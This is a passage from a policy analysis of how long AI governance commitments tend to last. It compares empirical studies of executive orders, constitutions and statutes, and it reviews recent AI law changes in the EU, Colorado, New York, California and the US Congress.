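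Such comparisons are difficult to interpret. A country may protect unions in its constitution because unions are already powerful there, in which case the clause results from good treatment rather than causing it. Violations are also hard to count because the most repressive governments hide them best. *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, a review of Chilton and Versteeg's book, acknowledges these problems but concludes that their methods can produce credible results. The finding about free speech concerns average differences across countries, and a clause with no average effect could still have decided particular court cases.

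### Statutes and spending programmes

Congress must follow the same written procedure to repeal any ordinary US federal statute. That procedure alone therefore cannot explain why some statutes keep their original terms for decades while Congress strengthens or weakens others soon after passing them.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined whether the politics at the time a significant law passed partly explain whether it is later changed. They focused on divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress, and ideological disagreement between the House and the Senate. They also argued that complex laws are more likely to change because their effects are uncertain at the start, and that later majorities have a better chance of reopening a divisive law.

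An AI statute would probably be both complex and divisive, so these findings suggest that Congress would be likely to amend it. But an amendment can strengthen a law, and a study that records only whether Congress changed a law would count a tighter testing requirement the same as a looser one. The study also concerns significant laws, and minor ones may be amended less often.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked spending on federal domestic programmes set up between 1971 and 2003. They found that the party make-up of later Congresses strongly influenced whether a programme survived and how large it was. Their results contradict the old saying that temporary government programmes become permanent. A programme is safest while Congress has a similar party make-up to the one that created it, and an election can change that make-up even if the procedure for repeal stays the same.

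Spending is a less complete measure of a regulation's survival, since companies bear most of the cost of complying with a testing rule. It still matters for enforcement, because Congress could halve the budget of the agency that checks the tests without changing the AI law. Political scientists such as Eric Patashnik have also found that fights over implementation can pull a law away from its stated purpose without any repeal. Measuring a law's survival by its text would miss both kinds of change.

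### Why most executive orders survive

Most executive orders survive a change of party in the White House, even though a president can revoke one with a signature, so ease of revocation alone does not determine how long they last. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* examined about 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked roughly three-quarters of them.

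New presidents also tend to reverse few orders at first. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) reports James Pfiffner and Josh Lee's count of the orders that newly elected presidents reversed in their first 30 days. Nine presidents reversed three or fewer, and Barack Obama reversed the most, at eight. But *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on presidents who change earlier orders, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year and amended another eight.

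Besides revoking an order, presidents can amend or supersede it. The same manuscript finds that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Most amendments were modest, and fewer than 1% essentially rewrote the order.

The best-known study of which orders presidents revoke is Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), a survival analysis of revocations between 1937 and 2013 that used fixed features of each order and the changing political conditions it faced. Thrower expected presidents to revoke orders issued by presidents they disagreed with. She also expected orders issued under divided government to last longer, because a president facing a hostile Congress would write more moderate ones. The results supported her theory. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation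 and the Duration of Policy*, she attributed the durability of orders made amid conflict between the branches to their higher quality and broader consensus.

Conflict therefore seems to have opposite effects in the two literatures, since Maltzman and Shipan linked divisiveness to later change. The two results may be compatible, because opponents who force an author to moderate a rule could make it last, while opponents who narrowly lose a vote remain in place and try again. The durability of an AI rule would then depend partly on whether its opponents won any concessions in the negotiations.

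Lowande and Poznansky replicated Thrower's analysis and found that the original dataset attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president and omitted 20 others that appear in newer versions of the official tables. Correcting these errors left the results broadly similar. More seriously, the main estimates could become positive, negative or insignificant depending on the choice of control variables. The result for disagreement between the issuing president and the current one was the most robust.

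A single order from 1986 also accounts for about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's dataset, because Ronald Reagan used it to revoke more than 360 earlier orders at once. Survival models of this kind normally assume that each order ends independently of the others, an assumption these revocations violate.

Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked the simpler question of whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The average chance was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher when the order dated from a period of unified government. Both differences are in the direction Thrower predicted and are large compared with 11%, although most orders survived the term even under an opposing president.

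Presidents may keep orders they dislike because changing them is politically damaging. *Between Two Fires*, which covers orders between 1955 and 2013, finds that presidents altered fewer of them when they faced a hostile or united Congress or strong public disapproval. Revoking an order also requires staff time and consultation with agencies, and a new administration may prefer to use that time for something else.

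### Orders whose effects a successor cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky explain revocation by what an order does before the next president takes office. They separated orders whose effects are hard to reverse, such as selling land, releasing secrets or moving equipment, from orders that need continuing enforcement. About 41% of orders fell into the first group. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of that group and 30% of the rest. In the analysis of the next term, orders with hard-to-reverse effects were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked.

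In 2015, Barack Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment that the federal government had given to local police, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. The police returned it within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped much of it. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on the distribution of equipment. A database of revocations would record Obama's order as a failure, although it had permanently removed the vehicles.

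A president can also formally reverse a policy without being able to undo its effects. On his second full day in office, Obama reversed his predecessor's policy by ordering the closure of the prison at Guantánamo Bay within a year, but it never closed.

The classification is approximate. Lowande and Poznansky sorted 63% of the orders by matching words in their titles, and they assumed that agencies had carried out the orders. When each independently coded a sample of 200 orders, they agreed on 88.5%. They also could not show with confidence that a change of party matters less for orders whose effects are hard to undo, perhaps because presidents revoke their opponents' orders partly for show.

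By their criteria, an order requiring developers to report large training runs would probably be easy to reverse, because it works only while an agency keeps collecting reports. An order to set up an AI task force probably would be too, since they generally excluded advisory bodies from the hard-to-reverse group. Publishing the weights of a government-owned model would be hard to reverse, because no later president could retrieve the copies, just as none can make declassified information secret again.

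An order might also last by reducing opposition to it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model in which a president acts alone on behalf of a weak interest group, the group gains strength from the policy, and opposition to the policy softens. The outcome depends on the relative power of the interest groups. The model shows that this sequence is possible but does not test how often it occurs.

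### Using the figures for AI

Half of all constitutions end within nineteen years, while presidents never revoke three-quarters of executive orders. These figures don't show that an AI commitment is safer in an order than in a constitution, because the studies measure different things. A constitution ends when a new one replaces it, though many of its clauses may reappear in the new one. Many executive orders deal with matters that no later president cares enough about to revisit.

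A fair comparison would need similar commitments at different levels, but Lowande and Poznansky observe that researchers have given little explicit attention to the relative durability of laws and executive actions. Even that comparison would be open to doubt, because politicians choose where to put each rule and may reserve the more demanding procedure for commitments that already have wide support and would have lasted anyway.

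The average is also a poor guide to how long a disputed rule will last. The 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, although most orders remain in force after the president who issued them leaves office. Disagreement between presidents was the most reliable predictor of revocation, and it fits this case well. The likely winner of the next election and that person's view of the order are a better basis for estimating a new AI order's prospects than the average for all orders since 1937.

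Presidents issued an average of 46 executive orders a year between 1975 and 2024, but Trump issued 217 in the first ten months of his second term. Lowande and Poznansky's data end before that term began, so they cannot show whether orders issued at that pace last as long as earlier ones.

The largest gap concerns technology. Reagan's White House described the orders he revoked in 1986 as "obsolete or inactive". Until he revoked them, a survival analysis would have counted them all as enduring rules, however long ago they had stopped mattering. AI rules, such as the limits on training computation described earlier, could become obsolete much faster.

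Suppose the government has a 5% chance of repealing an AI threshold each year. The threshold then has an 86% chance of still being in force after three years. Suppose it also has a 20% chance each year of going out of date, as in the earlier illustration. If the two risks are independent, the chance that it is both in force and up to date after three years is 44%. Studies of older rules are of some use in estimating the risk of repeal but almost no use in estimating the risk that a threshold goes out of date.

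The risk that a rule is repealed and the risk that it becomes outdated are probably not independent. An outdated threshold might attract repeal because companies resent paying for tests that no longer serve a purpose, or it might survive because companies can meet it at no cost and have no reason to lobby against it. Lowande and Poznansky measured outcomes over presidential terms, and Thrower used yearly data on orders. Neither study was designed to track a rule whose subject might change several times before the next election.

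## What constitutions protect and what they block

Most of the constitutions in those studies were written before AI became a political issue. A search of constitutional texts and proposals up to early October 2026 found none that commits a government to preventing catastrophes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The search did not cover every country, so it could have missed one. It found clauses on brain data and personal data that courts could apply to some AI products, and a Greek proposal that names AI.

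### Chile's clause on brain activity

In October 2021 Chile added a paragraph to Article 19 of its constitution, which lists individual rights. The text, published in Diario Oficial's *Modifica la Carta Fundamental, para establecer el desarrollo científico y tecnológico* (2021), puts scientific and technological development "at the service of people" and requires respect for their physical and mental integrity. It leaves the conditions for using technology on people to a statute, which must especially protect brain activity and the information from it. The paragraph would plausibly cover an AI system that infers someone's mood from a recording of their brain, although it does not mention AI.

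Guido Girardi, one of the five senators who sponsored the amendment, soon invoked it in a case against Emotiv, a San Francisco company. Emotiv's Insight is a wireless headset that records the brain's electrical activity, which Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) call neurodata. Girardi received his headset in March 2022. It sent his recordings to Emotiv's cloud, and he could not export them because he had only the free licence. His lawyers argued that the company's policies exposed his brain data to hacking, resale and re-identification. Emotiv replied that he had consented, that the risks were hypothetical and that the law treated anonymised data as mere statistics.

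Girardi lost in the appeal court, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on August 9, 2023. It held that Emotiv needed specific consent before using customers' data for scientific research. It also found that Emotiv had violated the rights to mental integrity and privacy by selling the headset before the health authorities had assessed it. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs agencies to examine the device. Girardi had also asked the court to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy and to halt sales in Chile until it did, but the court ordered neither.

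It is unclear how much the amendment contributed to the ruling. The judges described it as a direct mandate of protection, but they also relied on the older right to privacy, a law on research with human subjects and a missing customs certificate, so they might have reached much the same result without it. The amendment calls for a statute, which Congress had been considering since 2020 but had still not passed after the ruling. Some Chilean lawyers objected to judges using an emergency remedy for individuals to change how a whole market works, especially when the health agency had told the court that the headset needed no authorisation.

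That remedy, the *recurso de protección*, makes the clause unusually easy to use. People whose listed rights are threatened can go straight to an appeal court, and they can bring a case against a private company as well as the state.

Chile has also made the clause easier to remove. Amendments to the chapter on rights used to need two-thirds of each chamber. In August 2022, ten months after the brain clause appeared, *Modifica quórums de reforma de la Constitución Política de la República* (2022), published in the Diario Oficial, lowered the threshold to four-sevenths. Removing the clause now takes 89 of the 155 deputies and 29 of the 50 senators, down from 104 and 34. The sponsors of a bill with the same four-sevenths rule, *Proyecto de reforma constitucional* (2022), wanted to stop a minority from holding a veto. Nothing suggests that they were thinking about brain data, but a constitutional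 promise also depends on the amendment rule, which politicians may change for unrelated reasons.

### Brazil's right to data protection

Brazil passed its general data protection law in 2018, and in February 2022 Constitutional Amendment 115 added "the right to the protection of personal data, including in digital media" to the fundamental rights in Article 5. Individuals can rely on the right in court. They can also use *habeas data*, an action to see or correct the records that public bodies and public databases hold about them.

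An ordinary amendment to Brazil's constitution needs three-fifths of each chamber in two separate votes. But Article 60 bars Congress from considering any amendment that would abolish individual rights. Data protection's place in Article 5 suggests that it is one of these rights, and if the courts agree, no amendment can remove it. This is close to what Albert calls permanent entrenchment, although a new constitution could leave the right out.

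In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI models. At the end of August it let Meta resume, with conditions. The authority acted under the 2018 data protection statute. Congress could not abolish the constitutional right to data protection, but it could cut the authority's budget or narrow its powers, which would leave few people able to stop another company from using personal data this way.

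Brazil's Amendment 115 made data protection a constitutional right, but it also gave the federal government the exclusive power to legislate on it. A state that wanted stricter rules on training data than the national ones would therefore have trouble enacting them.

### Greece and Kazakhstan

Greece's government has proposed a constitutional clause on AI. Evripidis Stylianidis, its lead lawmaker on the revision, presented the changes as a long-term guardrail on the use of AI, according to The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026). The clause would require AI to serve individual freedom and the prosperity of society, with the aim of reducing its risks and using its benefits (Proto Thema, *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*).

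Greece's AI clause is not yet law. Amending the constitution requires votes in two successive parliaments, with an election between them. If 180 of the 300 members support a proposal in the first parliament, 151 are enough in the second. If a smaller majority supports it in the first, it needs 180 in the second. On September 16, 2026, 161 members voted for the AI clause, 95 voted against it and 37 abstained by voting "present". Newsit's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reported that none of the government's 33 proposals reached 180.

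The next parliament, which Greeks are due to elect in spring 2027, will therefore need 180 votes to adopt the clause. It will also draft the final wording, according to Fakti.bg's *Гръцкият парламент одобри на второ гласуване предложенията за конституционни промени*, so it could strengthen, weaken or drop the clause. The same article reports a Greek broadcaster's view that proposals with many abstentions have better prospects, because the abstainers were postponing a decision, not rejecting the idea. Supporters and abstainers on the AI clause totaled 198, but many of them may not be in the next parliament.

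If the clause passes, a litigant could raise it in an ordinary case, since Greek courts can refuse to apply a statute they consider unconstitutional. But it would settle little about frontier models, because governments could defend both a strict licensing law and its later repeal as serving freedom and prosperity. Such general wording is at least unlikely to go out of date in the way that a limit on training computation would. This matters because the Greek constitution forbids a new revision until five years after the last one, so a mistake adopted in 2027 could not be corrected before 2032.

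Kazakhstan's new constitution, in force since July 1, 2026, has less to do with AI than its publicity suggested. Trend (2026) described the reform as fostering development "in the context of artificial intelligence", but the privacy article refers only to "digital technologies" in the unofficial translation that the government publishes, *The Constitution of the Republic of Kazakhstan*. The article guarantees the protection of personal data from unlawful collection, storage and use. Citizens can ask the Constitutional Court to review laws and regulations that directly affect their constitutional rights, but a complaint about a company would have to go to the ordinary courts.

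Amending Kazakhstan's constitution requires a national referendum with turnout above half and majorities in at least two-thirds of the regions and largest cities. Parliament may propose a referendum, but only the president can call one. These conditions would do little to restrain a president who is confident of winning. President Tokayev proposed a new parliament in September 2025 and scheduled a referendum on an entirely new constitution for March 2026. The human rights federation FIDH calculated in *Kazakhstan* (2026) that more than 80% of the text had changed, and condemned the result for weakening rights and strengthening presidential rule.

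### Free speech as a limit on AI rules

The US Constitution doesn't mention AI, but its existing clauses could make AI difficult to regulate. If the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents the government from licensing AI models, Congress could not overturn that ruling by statute. The rule against licensing would last until the Court reversed itself or an amendment overrode it, even though no legislature had voted for the rule.

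*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat two policies: a government licence for releasing advanced models and a system for keeping dangerous AI research secret. There was no ruling on either, so the paper draws on older cases such as *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which an academic challenged a licensing requirement for his encryption program. The courts treated the source code, which programmers read and discuss, as a form of expression. The Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, the version that only instructs a machine. The decision does not bind courts today, and the status of software remains unsettled.

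Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights because, like object code, they instruct a machine. It probably does protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model's help. On this view, a law against releasing the weights of models above a set threshold without a required safeguard is more likely to survive a court challenge than a law against publishing the method for training them.

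A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before publication, and courts presume that a direct ban of this kind is unconstitutional. To keep AI research secret, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing scheme that gives developers procedural safeguards. The usual standard for those safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. If a court decided that releasing an AI model was speech, a regulator that needed six months to test one might not meet that standard.

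Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, and an industry lawyer would contest their central distinction between what is functional and what is expressive in a model. They acknowledge the likely objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, so nobody can separate the two as one might with the plans for a building.

Free-speech arguments have had mixed results in AI cases so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's death, and the company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-generated election content because it restricted too much political speech, including satire.

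Disclosure duties have fared better in court in at least one case. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law compelled it to speak. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Courts generally allow the government to require factual statements about a product more readily than statements of opinion. A company challenging SB 53 could argue that its safety framework contains opinions about which risks are catastrophic, and the state could answer that the law lets each company write its own framework.

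Chilton and Versteeg find that rights work best when an organisation can defend them, which is discouraging for AI regulation. An AI developer has lawyers, money and a continuing reason to bring free speech claims. A clause that puts AI at the service of society benefits everyone a little, so it may depend on someone like Girardi being willing to sue.

### Delegated power and federal supremacy

Congress could avoid writing technical thresholds into a statute by letting an agency set them. The Supreme Court has made this harder through the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject a broad reading of the Environmental Protection Agency's power over electricity generation. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency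 would need new legislation to license frontier models. They also worry that the ordinary rulemaking process is too slow for AI.

The doctrine makes it harder to fix a procedure in law while leaving the technical content open. If Congress tells an agency only to "manage the risks of AI", the agency can keep up with the technology, but a court may hold that it had no authority to ban a release. A statute could probably avoid this by stating plainly that the agency may block releases and may revise the threshold as testing improves. But that wording would be harder to get through Congress, because opponents would see exactly how much power they were giving the agency.

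Federal law can also preempt state laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the same judge also blocked a California law that required large online platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes, mainly because of Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress passed Section 230 decades before generative AI and never considered the subject, but the statute still displaced the California law. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, because preemption must rest on the Constitution, a statute, a treaty or a regulation that a statute authorises.

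### Laws that only the voters can weaken

In California, a statute passed by ballot initiative is harder to change than an ordinary statute and easier to change than a constitution. Citizens put the proposed statute on the ballot by collecting signatures. If a majority approves it, the legislature cannot amend or repeal it without going back to the voters, unless the initiative itself permits the change. Its drafters therefore decide how much freedom future legislators will have to change it. The traditional rule that one legislature may not bind the next does not apply, because the voters impose the restriction under the state constitution.

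Proposition 24, a California privacy initiative, came out of a dispute over the legislature's freedom to amend its own statutes. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew an earlier initiative after the legislature hurriedly passed its own privacy act. An ordinary majority could weaken that act at any time, and Mactaggart feared that business lobbying would persuade legislators to do so. He put Proposition 24 on the ballot in 2020, and about 56% of voters approved it.

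The legislature can amend Proposition 24 by a simple majority, with the governor's signature, but only if the change is "consistent with" the measure and would "further" its purpose. Legislators can therefore strengthen privacy protections with an ordinary bill but need the voters' approval to weaken them. If they passed a weakening amendment anyway, opponents could ask a court to strike it down. Mixed bills, such as one that raised fines while exempting more companies, would be harder to judge.

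This protection covers the statute but not the rules written under it. Proposition 24 created a privacy agency and required it to write rules on automated decision-making, including people's rights to opt out. The agency published a broad draft in 2024, and businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to its cost and reach. The final rules of September 2025 were considerably narrower, and the change required no amendment to Proposition 24. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties on automated decisions. Congress could also override the measure, since an initiative is still state law.

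Companies can use initiatives as well. Uber, Lyft and other app-based firms paid for Proposition 22, also in 2020, which let them treat their drivers as contractors. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each chamber (70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators), and only if the change furthers the measure's purpose. An AI company could sponsor a mild safety law with a similar clause, and legislators who later wanted a stricter one would have to win a statewide vote.

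In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, combined their rival proposals for a California ballot initiative, which concerned how chatbots treat children rather than catastrophic risk. California puts citizens' initiatives on the ballot only at November general elections, so no AI initiative proposed for 2026 could have become law by early October.

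## AI statutes that were amended, delayed or replaced

Statutes passed by a legislature lack the protection that California gives voter initiatives. The European Union, Colorado and New York have each passed a prominent AI law since 2024 and then changed it before most of its duties applied. The U.S. Congress can also displace state laws, and it has considered several bills that would do so.

### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

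The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with start dates spread over three years. Its largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and their providers had until August 2, 2026, to comply. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, and their providers had until August 2027. The duties for both kinds of system include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and allowing for human oversight.

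On July 3, 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the EU AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission refused the next day. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* quotes its spokesperson as saying that "there is no stop the clock". Five days later, 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. But on November 19, the Commission proposed a delay through a bill known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

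The official reason for the delay was that governments and standards bodies were behind schedule. Nobody had finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance, and several member states had not set up their enforcement authorities. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that compliance was not realistically possible without them. The association also wanted deeper changes and worried that tying an urgent delay to a modest set of amendments would push legislators to finish quickly.

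The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed that the standards were ready, after a delay of up to 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same problem in 2027.

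The Council agreed its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament adopted its amendments on March 26. Both institutions already supported postponement, but twelve hours of talks in late April failed over how the Act should overlap with rules for particular products, according to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. As the talks resumed, the heads of seven companies, including Airbus, Mistral AI and Siemens, warned in a public letter that bureaucracy was driving industry out of Europe (heise online, *Wake-up call from industry*). The negotiators reached a deal on May 7. Parliament approved it on June 16, and the Council adopted it on June 29 (Council of the EU, 2026).

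The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The process took just over eight months. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the law did not change many start dates, including those for most of the Act's transparency duties.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
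|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, by use (hiring, credit and similar) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Most other transparency duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
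| Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

For some systems, the delay amounts to an exemption. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that first sells a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the duties. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Software changes often, so many systems will probably lose this exemption before long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

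The Omnibus also changed the content of some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. The Commission may also limit certain high-risk duties where product law gives equal protection.

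Other changes made the Act stricter. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, said in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* that a ban on "nudification" apps had been a key part of Parliament's mandate. The new bans cover systems designed to produce the prohibited images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office new powers, including inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, over systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them.

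Most importantly for frontier developers, the duties for general-purpose models kept their original start date. The Omnibus also preserved the Act's quicker procedure for adjusting the 10^25 computation threshold, under which the Commission can change the figure itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. This comes close to fixing a procedure in law while leaving the technical content open.

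It is hard to say whether the delay was a sensible correction or a concession to pressure. The standards were late, and enforcing duties that nobody knew how to meet would have helped few people. But the companies had asked for a two-year delay before the Commission accepted that argument, and they got most of it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracing every commitment to the later instrument that has to enforce it, a step it calls the handoff. The AI Act relied on standards that did not yet exist, so its opponents could point to the missing standards without having to win an argument against the high-risk duties themselves.

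### Colorado replaces its law before it applies

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. The Act required developers, and the businesses using their systems, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Most of those businesses also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. They had to tell people that AI was involved, explain unfavourable decisions and offer a way to appeal.

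These duties were due to apply from February 1, 2026. In August 2025 legislators met in a special session, failed to agree on a rewrite, and moved the date to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the Act. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled and 47 days before the original duties were due to take effect, so those duties never applied.

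Colorado's new law relies mainly on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". This description best fits the older duties to run a risk-management programme and carry out yearly assessments. If EPIC is right, a rejected job applicant in Colorado may learn that software played a part in the decision, but the employer has less of a duty to check the software for bias.

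The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, but they cannot fully explain it. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the Act, businesses had lobbied for them, and the legislature had already delayed the Act once before xAI sued. Nobody ever had to comply with the Act, so it is a poor example of a law that failed in practice. There were no audits to assess, and no applicants who had used its appeal process and might have defended it.

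Functional entrenchment takes time, because companies have to pay for compliance and people have to benefit from a rule before either group has a stake in keeping it. When a law applies long after it passes, opponents can organise before that protection exists. Kydland and Prescott recommended a waiting period to guard against short-term temptation, but in the EU and Colorado it gave governments time to change the rules before anyone had relied on them.

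### New York weakens a bill in order to sign it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to developers of the most powerful models. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it the following year, as New York governors often do, and the amendments weakened the law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

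The version of the Act that passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was close to the promise "no release above threshold X without safeguard Y". The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act closer to California's SB 53. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later violations.

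An early version also required outside evaluations, but CSIS reports that the requirement was fiercely opposed and is not in the signed text. Developers must instead disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. They must still publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In SB 53 and the EU code, the reporting deadline depends on how severe the incident is. The Act lacks the whistleblower protections found in most of the other laws and proposals that CSIS compared.

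New York's case differs from Colorado's in timing, because opponents of RAISE got most of what they wanted as a condition of the governor's signature. A study that tracked changes only from January 1, 2027, would count the law as intact, even though it had already lost its strictest duty.

### Federal preemption

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. There was less opposition than the margin suggests, because senators who had supported the moratorium, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

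President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, created a task force to sue states and barred those with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of their federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. As of late November 2026, no court appears to have ruled in any task force lawsuit or on the FTC's theory.

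A White House letter may have helped defeat a Utah bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed the bill, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. No federal law compelled Utah to drop it, and the letter would probably have carried less weight in a state run by Democrats. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to propose the bill again.

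Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

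On July 23 the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), four colleagues joined them, for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats, and the House referred the bill to two committees. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of RAISE and of the Utah bill. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and set rules for the people and businesses that use AI.

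Such a bill could strengthen or weaken AI safety, depending on whether the federal rule is a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from requiring more than federal law does, while a floor displaces only weaker state rules. If Congress required an audit every two years, a state could still require one every year under a floor, but not under a ceiling. Section 9(b) appears to set a ceiling in its three areas. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would turn it into a floor.

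A federal floor would be hard to apply to state laws that are stricter in some ways and weaker in others. A state might require more frequent audits than Congress but let a company choose a more lenient auditor, and someone would have to decide whether that law was more protective overall. Courts would face a similar problem with an amendment to California's Proposition 24 that strengthened some protections and weakened others.

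Companies argue that differences among state laws are costly in themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on his assumptions about adoption and productivity. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports a more concrete argument from Matt Schruers, who runs the association. He said at a December 1 debate that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

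At the same debate, Fiefia agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed freezing state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should match the strongest state protections. The three speakers disagreed less than they appeared to, since a strict federal law would meet most of Schruers's demand for consistency and much of Butler's demand for protection. But Congress might pass a weak law and bar states from going further.

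### Anthropic's draft bill

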